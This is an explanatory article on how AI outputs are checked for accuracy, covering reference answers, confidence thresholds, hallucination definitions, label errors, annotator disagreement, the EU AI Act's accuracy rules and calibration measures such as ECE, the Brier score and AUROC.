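# Checking the accuracy of AI outputs with reference answers and confidence thresholds, and why generated text is harder to check

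## What is checked, and when

There are two common ways to check whether an AI system's output is correct. One is to compare it with an answer that people already accept as right. The other is for the more usual case, when no such answer is available, and relies on a confidence score, a number that comes with the output and should express how likely it is to be correct. The user accepts the output only if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

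Reference answers and confidence thresholds both suit classifiers, such as spam filters, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. A generative system instead composes output, such as text or an image, that isn't limited to a fixed list. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate text. People use the same two methods to check this text, but they are much harder to apply. Comparing a classifier that sorts scanned documents into five types with a language model that writes short biographies on request shows where the difficulty starts.

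### How each system produces its output

The document sorter gives each page a raw score for each of five labels: invoice, form, letter, memo and résumé. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all five. If a page's raw scores are 4, 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.826, 0.112, 0.041, 0.015 and 0.006. The sorter outputs the label with the largest probability, here "invoice", and 0.826 is the obvious choice for a confidence score.

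The five probabilities always add up to 1, so one label has the highest probability for every page, even if only by a narrow margin. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a classifier that labels peer reviews as human-written, AI-generated or refined by a language model. It gives the example of a review with probabilities of 0.51 for AI-generated, 0.48 for human-written and 0.01 for refined. The classifier outputs "AI-generated", and a person who saw only that label would not know how close the top two probabilities were. A page that belongs to none of the five types, such as a street map, also gets one of the five labels.

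A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Maria Lund, a chemist invented for this example, and the text so far ends with "Maria Lund studied chemistry at the University of". The model might give 0.46 to "Oslo", 0.31 to "Bergen" and 0.08 to "Copenhagen", with the remaining 0.15 spread over all the other tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the software draws a marker that ends the text.

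Each of these steps is itself a classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. What makes the system generative is that it strings hundreds of such steps together, each depending on the tokens already drawn. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps, which is also how Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define it:

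p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the i-th token, and the bar means "given". A biography of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, even if nothing is wrong with it. The probability is low because there are many other ways to write a biography, and it would be lower still if the text were longer.

If Lund studied in Oslo, the random draw will still produce the claim that she studied in Bergen in about 31 runs in 100, in a sentence as fluent as the true one. The sorter, by contrast, normally gives the same label each time it processes the same page. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes AI outputs as typically non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different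 behaviour. A person who has checked one biography of Lund therefore knows rather little about the text that the next user will get.

### Scoring on known answers

People usually compare a system's outputs with the right answers before anyone relies on the system. To test the document sorter, somebody runs it on pages whose types people have already determined and counts the mismatches. The answers that count as correct are called the ground truth. They can be wrong too, because people or instruments produce them. If the sorter mislabels 60 of 1,000 pages, its error rate is 6%, and its accuracy, the share of outputs that match the ground truth, is 94%.

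If an office feeds the sorter 20,000 new pages a month, and they resemble the 1,000 old ones, about 1,200 of the labels will be wrong. The office can't tell from the error rate which ones are wrong, because the 6% describes the sorter's performance on the whole collection and is the same for every page.

Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings. Rao and colleagues argue that such settings cannot account for what happens in real use, and that developers must therefore keep measuring a system after its release. Scoring can continue during use, but only where someone does the work of finding the right answers.

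### Checking by confidence during use

The office can use the confidence score to find doubtful pages because it varies from page to page. Muric and Minton (2026) note in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* that conventional classifiers usually apply a single cutoff to this score. For decisions to accept or reject, they propose using an upper and a lower threshold and sending the cases in between to a human reviewer. One threshold is enough for the document sorter. If it is set at 0.80, the page that scored 0.826 goes straight into the invoice folder, and a page whose best label scored 0.55 goes to a clerk.

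Somebody has to choose a threshold such as 0.80, and the same score can mean different things for different systems. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a classifier for photographs of defects in industrial surfaces, with a threshold of 0.90 that its developers set without any systematic search. Of 270 test images, 237 fell below the threshold and went to human review. The classifier had mislabelled only 2 of those. It had correctly labelled all 223 images with scores between 0.60 and 0.90, so even a middling score from this classifier was a strong sign that the label was right.

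The opposite happened with a real document sorter. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 types that researchers commonly use to train and test such systems. One of the networks they trained on it, a ResNet-50 image classifier, then labeled pages of the same types from other sources. Its average confidence on those pages was 0.90, but it labeled only 62.1% of them correctly. Networks of this design are right about 91% of the time on the collection's own test pages, so someone who had tested only on those would have seen no problem with a confidence of 0.90.

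In the same audit, Larson and Leach ran nine classifiers on documents that, like the street map, fit none of the 16 types. Each classifier's average top probability was still between 0.82 and 0.93. They also set thresholds low enough to accept 95% of the pages from other sources that did belong to one of the types. With those thresholds, the best of thirteen trained classifiers still accepted 59.5% of the pages that belonged to none.

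The error rate above a threshold is therefore unknown until someone tests the threshold on cases with known answers. Suppose that 850 of the 1,000 labelled pages reach 0.80, and that 17 of those 850 have the wrong label. On pages like these, the sorter handles 85% by itself with an error rate of 2%, and the clerk receives the other 150 pages, which contain the remaining 43 errors. A different sorter with the same threshold could let through ten times as many errors. Calibration is the degree to which scores agree with results in this way. A threshold can be useful even when calibration is imperfect, provided that somebody has measured the errors that get past it.

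A threshold also has to be tested on cases that were not used to choose it. In the surface-defect case, both errors were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews instead of 237. But we know this only from looking at the answers. Two errors are very few, and a threshold chosen to suit one set of cases may do worse on the next. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, therefore requires that those responsible fix the acceptance limits before they look at the test results. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a similar rule for a production system that sorts content by quality. The developers choose thresholds on the current period's data and then freeze them for the next month, which the system has not yet processed.

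*PinSieve* also addresses a problem that arises once such a system is in use. Reviewers usually label the items that the system refers to them, but the items that pass automatically mostly stay unlabelled, so the harmful errors go unseen. The developers therefore audit a sample of the passed items and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. If an item had a 1 in 50 chance of being selected and turns out to be bad, it counts as 50 bad items. From the weighted counts they estimate the share of all bad items that the system let through. The audit again scores the system against known answers, but these answers are gathered late and take extra work to obtain. Without it, the office with the document sorter would have only last year's test for working out what 0.80 means.

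### Two senses of hallucination

When the document sorter labels a memo as an invoice, the mistake is simply called an error. Language models make a kind of error called a hallucination, which is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. These are two different faults, and writers on the subject often use the word for only one of them.

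One fault an output can have is being false about the world. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" in this sense, for confident, plausible falsehoods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example similar to the biography of Lund. When asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers involved, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, and when asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates. All six answers were wrong. The chatbot had not been given a document to contradict, so the errors were in how the answers compared with the facts about Kalai.

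The other fault is departing from a source, which matters when a user gives the model a text and asks for a summary or for answers based only on that text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary stating that the agency rejected it. A reader can detect this fault by checking the summary against the article, without knowing anything about vaccines. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), as language models became more capable, the meaning of "hallucination" widened from text not grounded in the input to include factually wrong text in general. Both meanings are still in use.

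In the vaccine example, the summary is wrong in both senses if the article is right. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two senses by treating an answer as a set of claims and comparing each one with a reference. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual correctness criterion, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference or gives a false specific detail, such as a wrong name or date.

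Suppose the reference for Maria Lund contains only the statement that she studied in Oslo. An answer that repeats only this statement is both faithful to the reference and true. An answer that she studied in Bergen fails both criteria, as does one that correctly places her in Oslo but adds a prize she never won. An answer that places her in Oslo and correctly adds that she later taught in Uppsala is true but unfaithful, because Uppsala is not in the reference. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in its source, although Valjakka and colleagues do not list this case.

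What a checker needs therefore depends on which sense is chosen. For faithfulness, the reference is the source, which is finite. Any short reference for truth about the world will omit most of what a biography might contain, so the checker has to look further or leave the statements it doesn't cover unjudged.

### What the checks require

Checking the document sorter depends on several conditions that are easy to overlook. A person can write down the right label for a page before the sorter processes it, and every possible output either matches that label or does not. The sorter produces one number for its whole output, and that number concerns the type of the page, which is what the office wants to know. The labelled pages must also resemble the pages that arrive later. ResNet-50 shows that this condition can fail even for a classifier.

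The biography of Lund meets few of these requirements. Many different texts would be acceptable, too many to write down in advance. A single text may contain twenty statements, eighteen of them true, so a checker can't mark the whole text right or wrong. Someone first has to break it into atomic claims, which are single statements that a checker can judge one at a time. Most of those claims have no reference answer. The model also computed hundreds of probabilities while generating the text, but each was for the next token, so the 0.31 for "Bergen" is not the probability that Lund studied there.

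## Measuring a classifier against known answers

Accuracy gives every mismatch the same weight, so it is a poor guide when one label is rare. Suppose a bank wants to find fraudulent card payments, and 100 of its 10,000 payments are fraudulent. A program that always answers "no fraud" labels the other 9,900 correctly, so its accuracy is 99% even though it finds no fraud.

### Precision, recall and base rates

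A confusion matrix is a table that counts the cases by their true label and by the label the classifier gave them. A working fraud classifier might produce these counts on the same payments:

| | Classifier says "fraud" | Classifier says "no fraud" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest payments | 200 | 9,700 | 9,900 |
| Total | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

The classifier's accuracy is 97.8%, lower than that of the program that finds nothing. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 80 of 280, or 29%. How much each one matters depends on the harm each kind of error does. Low recall means the bank loses money to fraud, and low precision means it blocks the cards of honest customers.

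Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.42 here. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels. The F1 score for "no fraud" is 0.99, so the classifier's Macro-F1 is 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the program that always answers "no fraud".

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that really have the label in question. Suppose someone tests the same classifier on 5,000 fraudulent and 5,000 honest payments. It still flags 80% of the fraudulent ones (4,000) and about 2% of the honest ones (101), so its precision is now 97.5%. A bank that relied on this test would be misled, because fraud is much rarer among its real payments and most of the alarms there would be false.

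### How far chance can move a score

A test uses only a sample of the cases that a classifier could meet, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If the document sorter labels 950 of 1,000 pages correctly, its measured accuracy is 95%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a measurement and the true rate, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points.

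About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so researchers usually report this test's result as a rate of 95%, plus or minus about 1.4 points. Halving that margin requires testing four times as many pages.

This formula fails if the sorter makes no errors, because the margin is then zero. It is better to find the error rates that would make a perfect result unlikely. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting all 300 answers correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Zero errors in 300 cases therefore rule out only error rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An office that processes 20,000 pages a month could still have nearly 200 wrong labels each month.

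A large test can also contain few cases of the kind that matters. The bank's test has 10,000 payments, but the 80% recall is calculated from only 100 of them, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

Chance can also make it unclear which of two systems is better. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested how well several models labelled 1,347 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, had a Macro-F1 of 0.799. AraBERT, a smaller Arabic model that the researchers had trained for the task, had 0.771. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.003 to 0.053, narrowly in GPT-5.6 Terra's favour. When the researchers combined each model's repeated runs into one decision per comment, the interval ran from −0.003 to 0.052, so the test no longer showed which model was better.

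These margins account only for sampling error. For the score to be sound, each case must also have exactly one correct label from a fixed list, the labels must be reliable, a mechanical rule must decide what counts as a match, and the test cases must resemble those the classifier handles in use.

Much of the evidence on these conditions comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used for more than a decade to compare image classifiers.

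### Cases with several right labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images in its validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. The annotators found objects from several classes in 33.3% of the images, and no object from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8%. One photograph with the label "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and objects from four other classes. A classifier that answers "desk" loses a point if only the original label counts as correct. According to Volkov and colleagues, that label usually came from the search query used to find the image.

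Volkov and colleagues used a different matching rule, which accepts any of the valid labels and treats some pairs of classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", as the same. With the new labels and this rule, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on labelled images, rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%. The new rule is also more lenient, since any of eight answers counts as correct for a photograph with eight valid labels. Volkov and colleagues point out that the new scores are not directly comparable with the single-label scores of the past decade.

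An office can run into the same problem with a letter that has an invoice printed on its lower half. Someone has to decide before the test whether "letter", "invoice" or both will count as correct.

### When the labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first systematic count of wrong labels in test sets. It covered ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers compared the labels with the predictions of trained classifiers and used an algorithm to flag the most doubtful ones. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest collections with many flags, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers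 agreed with it.

On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. Label error rates across the ten collections averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The rate in ImageNet's validation set was 5.8%.

These were minimum figures, because the crowd workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of the unflagged ImageNet images, they found a problem with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the figure for the whole validation set was closer to 20%. However, in more than half of the problem cases from the unflagged sample, the given label and another one were both right, so the 20% includes many incomplete labels as well as wrong ones.

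The re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues separates the two better. They put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%, made up of 4,150 images whose original label is not among the valid ones and 1,886 that show nothing from the list. Their own labels are also open to doubt. In an earlier case study on difficult images, the annotators reconsidered cases where a language model's answer differed from theirs, and they accepted the model's answer, wholly or in part, about half the time.

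If 3% of the reference labels are wrong in a test with two possible labels, a perfect classifier scores 97% because it disagrees with every wrong label, and a classifier that scores 100% is wrong in 3% of cases.

Wrong labels make lower scores uncertain as well. Suppose a classifier scores 95% on this test, where 3% of the labels are wrong. If it answers correctly wherever the label is wrong, three of the five points it lost are label errors, and its true accuracy is 98%. If it repeats every wrong label, those three points are errors that were marked correct, on top of the five it lost, and its true accuracy is 92%. A larger test reduces the sampling error but does not narrow this range.

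*TamilEOT* (2026) describes a system for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished a turn. The developers estimated that 97.1% of their test labels were right, and noted that a score much above this would mean agreeing with labelling errors. Their best model scored 86.13%, so the labels were not yet the main obstacle. The estimate was based on one listener's judgements of 197 clips, and three of those judgements later proved wrong.

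It is possible to correct a score for label errors if their rate is known. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) mentions a statistical approach by Lam and Stork that estimates a classifier's actual error rate in this way. A simple correction for two labels assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on rightly and wrongly labelled cases. If a is the true accuracy, m the measured accuracy and e the share of wrong labels, then

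m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, and so a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

With m = 0.95 and e = 0.03, the true accuracy is 97.9%.

The assumption behind this formula is doubtful, because classifiers can learn the habits of the people who label the data. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet classifiers using only the images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original, wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full test set, because these images are a small part of it.

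The results from 2026 are similar. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by almost 14 points on the new labels overall. But on the 2,763 images that have a single valid label and were previously mislabeled, EVA-02 is right for only 35.6%, while GPT-5.4 is right for 46.1%.

Wrong reference labels matter more as classifiers improve. If a test set has 10,000 cases with two possible labels, and 300 of the cases are wrongly labelled, a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both the correctly and the wrongly labelled cases will disagree with 485 correct labels and 285 wrong ones. Labelling errors then account for 37% of its recorded failures. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, the numbers are 97 and 297, and labelling errors account for 75% of the failures.

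A harder test built from cases that earlier classifiers failed will therefore contain wrong labels as well as hard cases. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label, or 44% after a statistical correction. Part of the estimate depends on judges that decide whether a label is wrong. On a comparable set of ImageNet images, about one in seven of the labels they jointly rejected was right (precision 0.86), and they missed about a third of the wrong ones (recall 0.68). Answer keys for language model tests can also contain errors.

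### When people disagree about the label

Calling a label wrong assumes that another one is right, and careful people do not always agree on which one. In the review by Northcutt and colleagues, at least two experts looked at each image, spending 67 seconds on average. They agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion.

Disagreement is more common when the label expresses a judgement. Bazaid and Zubiaga's full collection has 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the dialect labelled each one. All three agreed on 65.9% of the comments, and they split two to one on the rest. Fleiss' kappa was 0.532, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

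Carelessness does not explain these splits well. The researchers hid clear-cut comments among the others, and each annotator labelled between 95.3% and 100% of those correctly. When the same comment came up again in a later batch, annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average. But one of the three Moroccan annotators called 33.2% of the comments sexist and another called 55.3% of the same comments sexist, so they seem to have disagreed about what counts as sexist.

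*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) supports this explanation with posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Annotators marked the words that justified their label. For each pair of annotators, the researchers divided the number of words that both marked by the number that either marked. The average was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, so people who disagreed had evidently reacted to much the same words. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise found in a case study that disagreement came largely from stable differences between annotators.

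The usual solution is to take the majority label as ground truth. A comment that two of three people call sexist then counts the same as one that all three call sexist. A classifier that matched every majority label on the Arabic comments would score 100% but still contradict about 11% of the individual judgements, because one of the three annotators is outvoted on every split comment.

A majority-label score can also hide the kind of error a model makes. GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller Arabic models had fairly similar scores, but Bazaid and Zubiaga found that they made opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice about modest dress, even though its instructions contained the annotators' definition of sexism. The smaller models missed sexism that was implicit or took the form of rules for how women should behave. If a website's operators chose between them by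 score alone, they would not know whether to expect too many deletions or too few. A confusion matrix would show which error each model tended to make. The individual votes also show that errors were more frequent on comments that had divided the annotators.

Evaluators can also score a model against the votes themselves, so that the right output for a comment with a two-to-one vote is a probability of 0.67. But a moderator still has to delete the comment or leave it up, and *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that such scores measure how well a model reproduces the spread of human opinion, not how good its decisions are.

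### When new cases differ from the test

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the classic study of how well test scores carry over to new cases, though newer image classifiers have long since overtaken the ones it tested. The researchers built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They gave crowd workers nearly the same task as before, picking out the images that showed a given class, and used the results to assemble a set of 10,000 images.

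Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The classifier that scored best on the original set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The sampling error for 10,000 images is at most about 1 point, so chance could not explain the fall. The most recent classifiers lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The researchers reasoned that the most recent classifiers should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted them to the old test images.

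The main suspected cause was the choice of images. Recht and colleagues had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it. They built three test sets from the same pool of images and removed incorrect ones from each by hand. The set meant to match the original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original. At 0.85, accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original, and at 0.93 it was 2.1 points higher. A detail of how people chose the images could therefore change the score by about 14 points, even though the labels in all three sets were supposed to be right.

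*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that the matching was flawed. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers, so some estimates were too high by chance. High estimates were more often due to chance in the new pool, because it contained more doubtful images than the original test set, which people had already filtered. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new test was harder. After correcting for this, they could not account for 3.6 (±1.5) points of the original 11.7-point drop.

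*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) adds that images with several valid labels contributed to the drop. The 2019 result is therefore weaker evidence that classifiers fail on new images than it first seemed. It is still good evidence that measured accuracy depends on how the test was assembled, and that classifiers can keep their ranking even when a change shifts all their scores.

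The drop can be much larger in ordinary use, where nobody matches the new cases to the old ones. When Larson and Leach tried a document classifier on pages from other sources, the drop was nearly 30 points.

Some test sets differ from real use by design. Sexist comments are rare enough that a random sample would have contained few of them, so Bazaid and Zubiaga used a language model to find likely ones and included more of those. The model had marked 16.8% of all the comments they collected, but 41.9% of those they sampled for labelling. In the final collection, 42.3% of the comments are sexist by majority label. The test is therefore more informative about sexist comments, but precision measured on it won't apply to an ordinary comment section. A classifier that flags 80% of sexist comments and 15% of the others would have a precision of 80% on such a collection, but only 37% where 10% of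 comments are sexist.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires accuracy reporting for high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products already covered by EU product rules. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state their levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics".

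Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and names no metric. *Recital 74*, on the European Commission's website, says only that the level should suit the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Much therefore depends on which metrics count as relevant. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on a watch list, a face recognition system that never reports a match is 99.99% accurate. A buyer would need its recall and precision, and the base rate in the test, to see that it is useless. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, but it does not say how large a test should be or who should check the labels.

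These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need to comply were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product rules. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

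## When a confidence score can be believed

Before relying on a confidence score, a user needs to know whether, for example, outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are right eight times in ten.

Weather forecasters faced this question early because they give probabilities every day and soon learn what happened. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the forecaster's other probabilities. A single day can't show whether 30% was right, because it either rains or stays dry. Dawid cites earlier research in which experienced forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

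For a classifier, perfect calibration means that

P(output is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, which covers only the label that the classifier outputs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) also gives a stricter definition that covers every label. Under the stricter definition, about 11% of the pages to which the document sorter gives a probability of 0.11 for "form" should be forms, even though the sorter outputs a different label for most of them.

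### Measuring the gap

Few pages get exactly the same confidence, so nobody can count how often the sorter is right at 0.826. Researchers therefore group predictions into intervals of confidence, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only five pages.

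The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of predictions and n_b the number in bin b. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall into a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 into a bin with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.72. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038. The formula leaves out the direction of each gap, so a reader can't tell from the ECE alone that the classifier is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second.

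The ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned, even when the classifier and its predictions stay the same. If all 1,000 predictions go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.85, the accuracy is 0.828, and the ECE falls to 0.022, because the two gaps partly cancel. If the 600 confident predictions consist of 300 with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.94, and 300 with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.86, putting these two groups in separate bins raises the ECE to 0.050.

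Wide bins can therefore hide errors, but narrow bins may hold so few predictions that chance variation looks like error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8, exactly eight will be correct only about 30% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy in such a bin is about 0.10. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that this kind of bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. It mentions a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the number of predictions, so that a thousand times as many predictions would justify only ten times as many bins.

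Two published figures for expected calibration error (ECE) are only roughly comparable unless the researchers grouped predictions into the same confidence bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions. The choice of bins matters most when confidence takes only a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2, a language model that mostly stated confidences such as 95 or 100, differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins.

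Calibration also depends on the reference labels. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.67 for "sexist" to comments that two of three annotators called sexist. The majority label is "sexist", so the measured accuracy is 100% and the classifier looks badly underconfident, even though 0.67 matches the share of annotators who chose that label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard methods for correcting calibration all assume that each case has a single right label.

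### The Brier score

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the Brier score alongside the ECE, because binning tends to make the ECE too low. The Brier score needs no bins. For each case, it is the sum of the squared differences between the classifier's probabilities and the right answer, which counts as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The page from the first section had probabilities of 0.826, 0.112, 0.041, 0.015 and 0.006. If it is an invoice, its score is

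(0.826 − 1)² + 0.112² + 0.041² + 0.015² + 0.006² = 0.045.

If it is really a form, the score is 1.47. The classifier's Brier score is the average over all cases, and lower is better. Some researchers also divide by the number of labels, which changes the scale.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces this definition back to work by Winkler and Murphy in 1968. To see why it holds, take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is q and reports r. For a yes-or-no event it is enough to count one squared difference, (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't. The expected score is

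q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can change only the term (r − q)², which is smallest when r equals q. If q = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

Many other rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is also proper, and classifiers commonly learn by minimising its average over the training cases.

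### Calibration and discrimination

Dawid notes that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on 20% of days, a daily forecast of 20% meets this standard but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

The same trick works for the classifier with 1,000 predictions, which is right 82.8% of the time. Replacing all its confidence scores with 0.828 would lower the ECE from 0.038 to zero. But the new scores would have no discrimination, which is the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones. The old scores had some, because they divided the pages into a group of 600 with 90% accuracy and a group of 400 with 72%.

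The Brier score takes both properties into account. If the original confidences are exactly 0.95 and 0.70, their Brier score for "this output is correct" is 0.136, while the constant 0.828 scores 0.142. The better-calibrated scores are therefore worse overall. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so useless predictions can achieve a perfect ECE. They also give the standard way to split the Brier score into parts:

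Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how common each outcome is. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and reliability is the squared calibration gap. For the original scores, the parts are 0.1424 (uncertainty) − 0.0078 (resolution) + 0.0017 (reliability). The constant has no calibration gap, but it also has no resolution.

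The usual measure of discrimination on its own is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct outputs that pass against the share of wrong outputs that pass, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every correct output ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

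In the example, 828 correct and 172 wrong outputs form 142,416 pairs. The correct output has the higher confidence in 60,480 pairs, and another 64,656 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (60,480 + 32,328) / 142,416 = 0.65. With a constant confidence of 0.828, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. For a yes-or-no classifier such as the bank's fraud detector, researchers more often compare the scores of fraudulent and honest payments, but the calculation is the same.

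AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it at 0.65 but raises the ECE to about 0.40. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) notes that a medical model can likewise rank patients correctly by risk and still overestimate everyone's risk. It also cites a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a measure of discrimination, but only 36% came with a measure of calibration.

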